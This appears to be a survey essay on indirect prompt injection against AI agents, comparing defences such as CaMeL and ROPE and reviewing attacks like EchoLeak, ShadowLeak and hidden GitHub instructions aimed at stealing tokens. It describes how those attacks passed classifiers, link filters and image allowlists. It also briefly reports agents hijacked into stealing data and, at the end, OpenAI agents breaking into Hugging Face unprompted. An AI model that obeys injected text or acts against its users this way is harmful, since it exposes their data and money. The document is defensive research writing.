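The rule's great advantage is that a developer can apply it from a list of the agent's tools, without estimating how easily the model can be fooled. But it is coarse, since a trusted friend may forward a stranger's message and the hostile text then arrives from an approved address. Many of the most useful assistants need all three properties, and for them the rule amounts to requiring human approval. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and allows an agent's properties to change within a session. An agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently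 lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

### Six patterns and what they forbid

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable protection against prompt injection while they depended on current language models, so they asked which more limited agents could still do useful work. Their guiding principle was that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They described six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

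| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Letting the results of actions reach the model | Very little, since the model only picks from a fixed list |
| Plan, then execute | Adding or changing actions after reading outside text | Altering what goes into a planned action |
| Map-reduce | Letting a model that reads one document use tools or affect how others are read | Getting that document misclassified |
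| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that controls the tools | Supplying a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | Departing from a program written before any outside text arrives | Altering the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in view while the model writes its answer | Using instructions in whatever text remains |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it sees any calendar entry. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

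A fixed plan gives weaker protection when its tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies files and commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce suits jobs that divide into small judgements. For example, to collect the month's invoices, the application gives each file to a separate model, which may answer only yes or no. A hostile file can trick the model into counting it as an invoice, but its author could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. The restriction works because a yes or no leaves no room for instructions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, was less sure about a looser restriction in the same paper, which lets names of up to 30 characters reach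 a coding agent. He suspected that an inventive attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a name that short.

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), two months after the first version of the paper by Greshake and colleagues. A privileged model has access to the tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model without tools. The privileged model can issue the instruction "show the user summary 1" without seeing the summary's contents.

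### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in Willison's design. Willison (2025) reproduces their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read any of the attacker's text.

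Their system, CaMeL, also tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's parts precisely. For Bob's document, CaMeL would work roughly as follows.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no notes, emails or other outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the meeting notes in a variable that the planning model can refer to but not read.
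3. The interpreter passes the notes to a quarantined model without tools, which returns an email address and a document name.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values derived from the notes inherit the notes' labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

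The program might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Find the document he asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The labels follow simple rules. If the program computes a value z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y), and readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

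So z has all the sources of x and y, and only people allowed to read both may read it. A policy can then require that a document be sent only to people allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy of this kind, along with one that allows important actions only when the decision to take them is based on trusted data.

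If the attacker has replaced Bob's address, the program still runs as written and reaches the last line. The substituted address came from the notes, which others can edit, and its owner has no right to read the document, so under the policy the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. The interpreter would also have to ask about Bob's real address if it came from the same notes and Bob was not already a permitted reader, because both addresses would have the same labels and the check doesn't try to guess which text is hostile.

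### What CaMeL's protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests by other groups support this on security but also show a large loss of usefulness.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo, adapted version of CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| AgentDojo banking, policy checks on | None | 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) |
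| AgentDyn, four models | Not informative | None |

The full AgentDojo run comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), whose own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks and let a few attacks through. The banking results come from Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, where turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, report that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, which depend on helpful instructions from third parties. All three groups compared CaMeL with their own systems and had to adapt or rerun it, so a team that tuned it carefully might do better. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this type at up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo.

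Garby and colleagues' reruns also show which part of CaMeL stops which attacks. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would not normally contain. A program that summarizes recent transactions, for example, has no line that sends money. Planning before reading usually defeats these attacks without labels. In the other 47 cases, the program already contains an action the attacker could exploit, so labels and policies matter.

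In one exception, the planning model was asked to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, and it wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named. With the policies off, this gave an attacker back the control the design was supposed to remove.

CaMeL is less useful both because its planner must write a complete program without seeing the data, which is difficult, and because its policies forbid some tasks outright. Better models should help with the planning. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL without policies and found that more capable models tended to lose less usefulness. But a better planner can't complete a task that the policies forbid. Both models that Garby and colleagues ran with policies enabled completed 37.5 per cent of tasks.

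Peters-Gill and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that delegate to other agents. They protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hostile instruction in the applicant database passed safely through two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

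One proposed remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. The average difference between the last two is small, but the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL include the kind a determined attacker would look for.

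Label tracking is also easy to get slightly wrong. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a variable stays the same because a secret condition was false, its value reveals something about the secret, but it is still labeled public. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that rules out such leaks.

Other objections are practical. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, object that a company can't add CaMeL to an existing agent without rebuilding the software that runs the agent's tools. Their alternative monitors the agent's actions on the operating system and requires no changes to the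 agent. It retained at least 96.8 per cent of the agents' usefulness, but the share of attacks it stopped ranged from 61.1 to 100 per cent across four models. It is attractive for a company that would otherwise do nothing, though it lacks much of the certainty that made CaMeL interesting.

### Checking where a value came from

Many of CaMeL's failures occur when the user wants the agent to rely on something outside the request. ROPE, a system built by Ma and colleagues, tries to allow this by deciding which outside sources the agent may rely on for each task. It checks the details of an action just before the agent takes it, instead of fixing the plan in advance or hiding text from the agent.

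An application can trust a detail such as a payee or web address if it comes from the user's request, the user's own records, such as a list of completed orders, or a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, as an email service can authenticate a sender's address. Ordinary web pages and files don't qualify, even if the user mentioned them, because anyone might have written part of their contents.

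For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request, along with some trusted account facts and a table of sensitive details, and chooses which origins to accept for each one. It never sees the outside text. When the agent later proposes an action, ordinary code allows a value v for a detail restricted by origin only if

v occurs whole in some text c from an accepted origin.

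"Whole" matters because an attacker might own a web address that forms part of a trusted one.

Suppose the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, and an attacker sends another email signed "Alice" with a different bank account. The second email may fool the agent into trying to pay that account. The code blocks the payment because the account number appears only in a message from an address that isn't Alice's. Rewording the message doesn't help the attacker, since the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

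Ma and colleagues tested several versions of the rule on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Their results show an unusually clear tradeoff between protection and usefulness.

| Which values the check accepts | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Any value found anywhere | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| ROPE, with origins chosen for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |
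| Fixed default origins | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Only values in the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |

ROPE kept the attack success rate at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent across four models. At best, the agent completed 84 per cent as many tasks as it did without a defence. Attacks adapted to ROPE were little more effective. DRIFT, the strongest competing defence, relies partly on a model's judgement during the task, and similar attacks raised its failure rate with one agent from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent.

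These results depend on a good router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose to 5.8 per cent because the weaker router relaxed the default rules too often. When they forbade any relaxation, the rate fell to zero for every router, but agents with the cheaper routers then completed only 15.0 to 18.3 per cent of their tasks.

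The guarantee also depends on the platform identifying senders correctly. An attacker who broke into Alice's account would pass the check, and would probably fool her friends too.

In a typical ROPE failure on a harmless task, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it, following the payment instructions inside. ROPE refused to pay because the account number appeared only in the bill, and it could not distinguish the electricity company's number from one that an attacker had inserted. Refusing was safer than risking a payment to an attacker, but it left the bill unpaid. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something, 83 involved a value that came only from text an attacker could have written.

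### A false summary needs no forbidden action

All these designs control actions, but an attacker may only want to change what the user believes. An assistant permitted only to read and describe a page can still describe it falsely. Much of what Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat do, such as denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, would get past every check described so far.

The attacks that still succeeded against ROPE show how large this gap is. Ma and colleagues found 51 across all their standard attacks. In 23, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote, so the reply itself was the harm. In another 21, the agent did something the user had allowed, such as messaging a colleague, but included the attacker's content. In the last 7, the user had let certain details depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

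One of CaMeL's two failures in its original evaluation was similar. The assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as a success for the attacker because the quotation contained the text used to detect a successful attack. In the other, the assistant made a payment by following instructions in a file, as the user had requested. CaMeL's designers regard this as outside the problem they set out to solve.

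The designers mostly answer that they never promised to prevent misleading replies. Ma and colleagues consider such replies beyond any defence that checks tool calls, and suggest that platforms could certify content as well as senders. Meta classes misinformation in a reply as a less serious consequence that its rule does not address. That is reasonable for a hotel recommendation but less convincing for a summary of medical results or a contract, where users may do the damage themselves by acting on a false answer.

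Beurer-Kellner and colleagues can restrict a model's output to a yes or no, but that is too short for a summary. When the output is free text, the user still depends on the model to recognise and ignore the injection. Cullen's point that some safety work belongs in the model is hardest to dispute in such cases.

### Someone has to write the policies

The protection a policy check gives depends on the quality of the policy it enforces. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to specify security policies and keep them up to date. Willison found this worrying because, after two decades of work on application security, he still had trouble with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service.

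According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule about a whole job. For example, a security team may require its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. The agent would break this rule by omitting a step, not by making a forbidden call. Their extension checks the planned program before it runs for any path that would break such a rule. If it finds one, it sends the planner an explanation so that the planner can try again.

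Designers have tried to spare users the work of writing policies. Ma and colleagues had a model draft ROPE's table of sensitive details once for each set of tools, then reviewed it themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues' approach can use a model to translate a rule from ordinary English into formal logic. In both cases the model works from trusted text, so an attacker can't inject instructions at that stage. But the model can still make mistakes, and ROPE's guarantee doesn't cover any detail missing from the table. A company that buys an assistant will probably rely on the vendor's default policies.

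### Approval requests and tired users

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. CaMeL's designers, Meta, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues all recognise that people who get too many requests start approving them without looking. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

Even an attentive user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the draft of an outgoing email might hide stolen data in invisible characters. They add that reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

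Kolluri and colleagues have the best reply to this criticism. They argue that people compare these defences with the wrong alternative. Commercial agents without these defences already ask for approval before many important actions, whereas an agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy. On AgentDojo, even a basic label-tracking agent reduced requests by up to a factor of 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Their own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning, cut requests by up to a factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES, an earlier system of the same kind.

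The agent can also ask the user to approve a piece of text once. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user approves the email and the agent carries out all ten, where a simpler system would have asked for approval ten times. This is an improvement for users who read the email, but those who don't can authorise all ten actions with one click, including any that an attacker added to the list.

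The measurements can't show which effect is larger. Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests on tasks that were not under attack, and assumed that a person would approve each one. Fewer requests should leave people more attention for the rest, but nobody in these tests had to decide whether a request was genuine.

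## How practical and immediate the threat has proved

Policy checks like CaMeL's can halve the number of tasks an agent completes, so developers considering them will want to know how likely an attack is. In May 2023, Greshake and colleagues wrote that discussions of language-model safety were "sometimes driven by futuristic risks", such as models that seek power. They agreed that those risks were worth evaluating, but said that their own attacks were practical with existing technology and might cause users immediate harm, and that attackers had incentives to use them.

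Each part of this claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can show that an attack is practical by carrying it out on a real product. The best evidence that attackers have an incentive is that people with something to gain have tried the attack, and showing harm requires identifying someone who was harmed.

### Cheap attacks and costly ones

Greshake and colleagues drew on a critique of earlier research into machine-learning security, much of which concerned attacks that use gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output would change with each small change to its input. An attacker can use it to alter a malicious file, for example, so that a detector classifies the file as safe. The attacker normally needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradient, or a great many queries to estimate it.

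In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues objected that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that companies had therefore given defences against the mathematical attacks a low priority. In a summary for their conference talk the following February, they reported that they had found no real incident in the AI Incident Database in which anyone used gradients. A security company then gave them data from its phishing website detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

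They explained this by saying that an attacker will choose whichever method takes the least money and effort. Researchers had rarely measured either. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a figure in dollars, and none counted human effort. Many counted queries to the model instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. The number of emails that contestants sent in LLMail-Inject may mislead in the same way.

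The phishing data could not show whether real attackers compute gradients. A successful gradient attack might have left the detector confident that a page was safe, and that page would not have appeared among the uncertain ones. The speakers themselves said, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their view has lasted, however, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's work to argue that such attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems.

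Prompt injection fitted the critique very well. Greshake and colleagues argued that it required less technical skill and money than earlier attacks, and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. They suggested that researchers might have neglected this kind of attack. They also attacked whole applications, whereas Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation.

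But the argument that attackers prefer easier methods also works against the 2023 claim. A thief can compare injection with ordinary phishing as well as with gradient-based attacks, and phishing works on people who have no AI assistant. Even if injection is easy, a thief has little reason to use it if another method is easier or more reliable.

Demonstrations can't show how practical and immediate the threat is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them on live products without malice. In those cases, it was unclear who would want to carry out the same attack with malicious intent. The tests on Bing Chat were also academic demonstrations on a live product.

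### Official warnings and what they asked for

Government agencies took up the subject quickly. In May 2023 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2023), said in a position paper that large language models brought new security risks and made some known threats worse. According to Koltermann, the February version of the Greshake paper was one of the reasons for the position paper.

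On 18 July 2023 the BSI issued a formal warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability". The agency's reason, as Dominicus summarises it in *Indirect prompt injections in KI-basierten Apps*, was that there is no boundary between data and instructions. The BSI asked companies to include indirect injection explicitly in a systematic risk analysis and to have a person authorise potentially critical actions before an application carried them out.

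OWASP put prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications and kept it there in the 2025 edition. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) cites OWASP's advice to treat external content as untrusted and to filter it for known attack patterns. Treating external content as untrusted is still sound advice, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed weaknesses in filtering.

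In slides for a talk, Endres says that the German warning and the OWASP ranking both rest on his group's research, and that Greshake co-wrote OWASP's document. The warning and the ranking are therefore not independent confirmation of the 2023 paper. They show that specialists found its argument convincing, but not that the attacks had victims.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives developers a common vocabulary and a way to check which properties of a system an attacker could violate. It is a classification, so it requires less of developers than NIST's general catalogue of security controls for government systems. In *EchoLeak*, a study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Reddy and Gujral (2025) matched each step of the attack to controls from that catalogue. These include least privilege, input checks, limits on where information may flow, and audit records, all of which are standard practice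 for ordinary software.

In August 2025, Germany's BSI and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published joint design principles for LLM-based systems, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). The principles apply "zero trust", an approach in which no part of a system trusts another by default. ANSSI's summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), lists three main requests: limit the system's access rights, make its decisions transparent, and keep critical decisions under human supervision.

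The BSI has also written guidance for companies that use ready-made models such as GPT. The guidance recommends secure prompts, filters, zero trust and monitoring for unusual behaviour, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. These measures are meant to make attacks harder or less damaging, but they don't guarantee immunity. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warned companies not to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection.

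The advice has changed little since 2023, even though models have become much better at resisting injections. The agencies still want developers to restrict what an application can do and to have a person approve dangerous actions.

### EchoLeak and other demonstrations

Other researchers later tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Greshake and colleagues had been unable to try. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link in invisible characters. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

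In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security developed EchoLeak, an attack that worked without the victim clicking anything, and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker would email an employee and wait until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack then had to get past a series of defences.

1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections. The email was worded as a request to its human reader, and the classifier missed it.
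2. Copilot placed confidential details from its context in a web address in its answer. A filter removed external links written in one format but overlooked another.
3. The address was presented as that of an image, so the chat window requested it automatically.
4. The chat window could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses, and it passed the request on to the attacker.

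The third step used the same weakness that Greshake and colleagues had shown at Black Hat in August 2023. By 2025, Microsoft had a separate defence at each stage, and the attack got past all of them. This strongly supports the claim that injection is practical, because Microsoft knew about the problem and had put considerable effort into addressing it.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure the harm an attack could do, and Microsoft said it knew of no customer who had been attacked. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system,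 though only researchers are known to have used the attack.

The same 2026 paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Again, there was no sign of a campaign against real users, but a victim could easily have missed an attack, because the web request came from the service's servers and might have left no record in the victim's browser or company network.

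More demonstrations followed in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days. One of them, the security firm Manifold Security, showed that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check whether a person had clicked. If the user had allowed it to act without asking, it read the data silently.

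The rival extension forged a click and did not need to manipulate the model's output, so this was not a prompt injection. It was still a confused deputy, but one that a programmer can fix by checking where the click came from. Headlines about hijacked agents often group such flaws with injections, which makes injection look more common than it is.

### Injected text in the wild

Demonstrations are the work of researchers. To learn what other people do, several teams searched public text for instructions aimed at AI systems.

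| Survey | What the team searched | Instructions to AI found | Attempts to steal data or secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus targeted searches | 15,387 | 13 |
| Google | Web archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | No count published | "A small number" |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million items on GitHub | 2,281 | 19 |

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches by hand to exclude articles about prompt injection, they had found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 10 injections per million addresses. The other 3,312 came from searching directly for the phrases on two search services for internet-connected machines, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

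More than half of the 15,387 injections were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by telling it to produce random numbers or other rubbish. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. An injection could have several purposes. Thirteen were meant to obtain data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt.

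In the Common Crawl sample, four-fifths of the injections came from the websites' own operators. Most seem to be defending their pages against companies that scrape text. They are using the technique that Greshake and colleagues described, but a website owner who objects to scraping is hard to see as an attacker in the usual sense. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had imagined governments using the technique to identify journalists and spread propaganda. The survey has no category for either use, although the team could not determine the purpose of about 2,600 injections.

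The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages containing them. They presented each page in four ways, and the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, for small models given only a page's plain text, which did not show that the instruction had been hidden. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

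In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, and pages designed to trap AI visitors with endless text. A few injections were meant to make the AI delete the user's files or steal data, but they were crude, and some were plainly experiments. Google saw little sign that criminals had adopted the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

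Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure is hard to interpret without the underlying count, because a rise from 25 cases to 33 and a rise from 25,000 to 33,000 would each be 32 per cent.

GitHub is a better place to look for serious attacks because anyone with an account can post on a public project, and the project's agents often read those posts. Some of those agents can run commands or hold credentials. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched problem reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents.

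The researchers confirmed 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the 2,281 findings were harmless messages that projects had left for their own agents. A language model labelled 1,019 items as attacks after an earlier check had removed others, but the researchers read them and confirmed only 32. They found the other 11 among items the model had put in a different category. A company that published its detector's output unchecked could exaggerate the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

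There were only 43 attacks, but they were often well informed. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as passwords and access tokens, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and the other eight tried to forge its verdict on a report. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were against projects belonging to six large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In nine cases, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, and so must have read the project's configuration first. On Google's Gemini command-line tool, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with hidden instructions for the agent that looked for duplicate reports. The instructions were to copy the project's access token to a place from which it could leak.

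Other attacks were less ambitious. In a request for a new Discord game command, one attacker asked the coding agent to add a hidden feature that would award them a million points. Eleven of the 43 attacks came from a single account and contained instructions for any agent working on that account's projects to star them all.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks to five current models with simulated tools. Four never complied, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, complied fully or partly with 8 of the 43 attacks (19 per cent). It was the smallest and fastest model they tested, and a company that wants an agent to read every new report has good reason to choose such a model. Each model had one chance to respond, and the researchers replaced the projects' real prompts with short ones of their own, so the test does not show whether any of the attacks worked at the time.

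Some of the models that resisted the hidden text also left more items unanswered because of it. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, compared with 6 after the researchers removed the text. This does little harm on GitHub, where the attacker only prevents the agent from processing the attacker's own report. But if one email made an assistant refuse to summarise a whole inbox, the attacker would have achieved a denial of service.

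The clearest evidence of a financial motive comes from two live campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported them in July. One campaign used a fake page of software documentation to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one. In both cases the attackers had pushed their pages up the search rankings and hidden the instructions from human visitors, much as Greshake and colleagues had predicted.

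Zscaler tested 26 models by sending its own agent to the sites, and four of them made the payment. Two models judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no reference to the real one. The fake documentation also tried to cheat human programmers, as one would expect from Apruzzese's argument. The scammers had already built a site to deceive people, and adding a few lines for AI agents took almost no extra effort.

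### Where the victims are

None of these sources identifies a person or company that lost money or data to an indirect injection. As far as anyone knows, Aim Security targeted only its own test accounts. Zscaler's payments took place in a sandbox, and the surveys counted text but did not track what happened to the agents that read it. A sceptic could fairly say that this is little evidence of harm from a risk that has topped OWASP's list for three years.

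One possible reason is that criminals still find it easier to deceive people. Google suggests that attackers used to regard injection as exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. The warnings may also have prevented some of the predicted harm, since Microsoft and OpenAI fixed EchoLeak and ShadowLeak before anyone is known to have used them.

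Victims are also hard to identify from the record. The surveys cover public web pages and GitHub, but the most damaging attacks in the 2023 paper arrive by email, which only the mail companies can search. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace in the victim's logs. Companies that discover a theft may have reasons to keep it quiet. The record therefore doesn't establish that nobody has lost anything, though the surveys are evidence against the idea that public text is already full of serious attacks.

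People who take the threat more seriously reply that exposure grows as agents gain more access. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that developers can't "solve" injection and move on, partly because models now automate more tasks across more kinds of content. Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency for cybersecurity research, holds that each new capability expands the attack surface and that developers should treat agents as security-critical from the start.

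This expectation is reasonable because an injection that could only spoil a summary in 2023 can now reach a payment system, so each success is worth more to the attacker. But better training makes successes rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

GitHub offers an early test of the threat, because agents there already have the kind of access that should attract attackers. Nakibly and Babo collected every public problem report and proposed change from June to September 2026. The number of new items per month grew by 55 per cent, and the number of projects found leaving hidden messages for their own agents rose from 11 to 69. Over the same period, attacks fell from 15 in June to 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, though 11 of the June attacks came from the account that wanted stars. The counts are too small and the period too short to rule out a later increase.

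The opportunity for attackers is growing nonetheless. Anyone who can comment on a project can imitate its hidden messages. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such messages, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. A forged message could work if the receiving software does not check the author, which they did not test. They saw no attack that copied a project's real messages. Of the 43 old attacks, 34 were still online and unchanged on 10 November 2026, and only one of the projects under attack had removed the text.

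On this record, Greshake and colleagues were right that their attacks were practical, and EchoLeak alone is enough to show it. They were partly right about incentives. Many people do write instructions for other people's AI systems, but most want to keep scrapers away or promote a website, and few are trying to steal anything. The claim about immediate harm has the weakest support. They wrote only that their attacks "might" cause it, which remains true, but the case for urgency now depends largely on what agents will be able to do next.

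That makes it more like the arguments about future risks they contrasted it with. The contrast has also weakened because those risks have become less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real victim, without any outsider having injected an instruction to attack.
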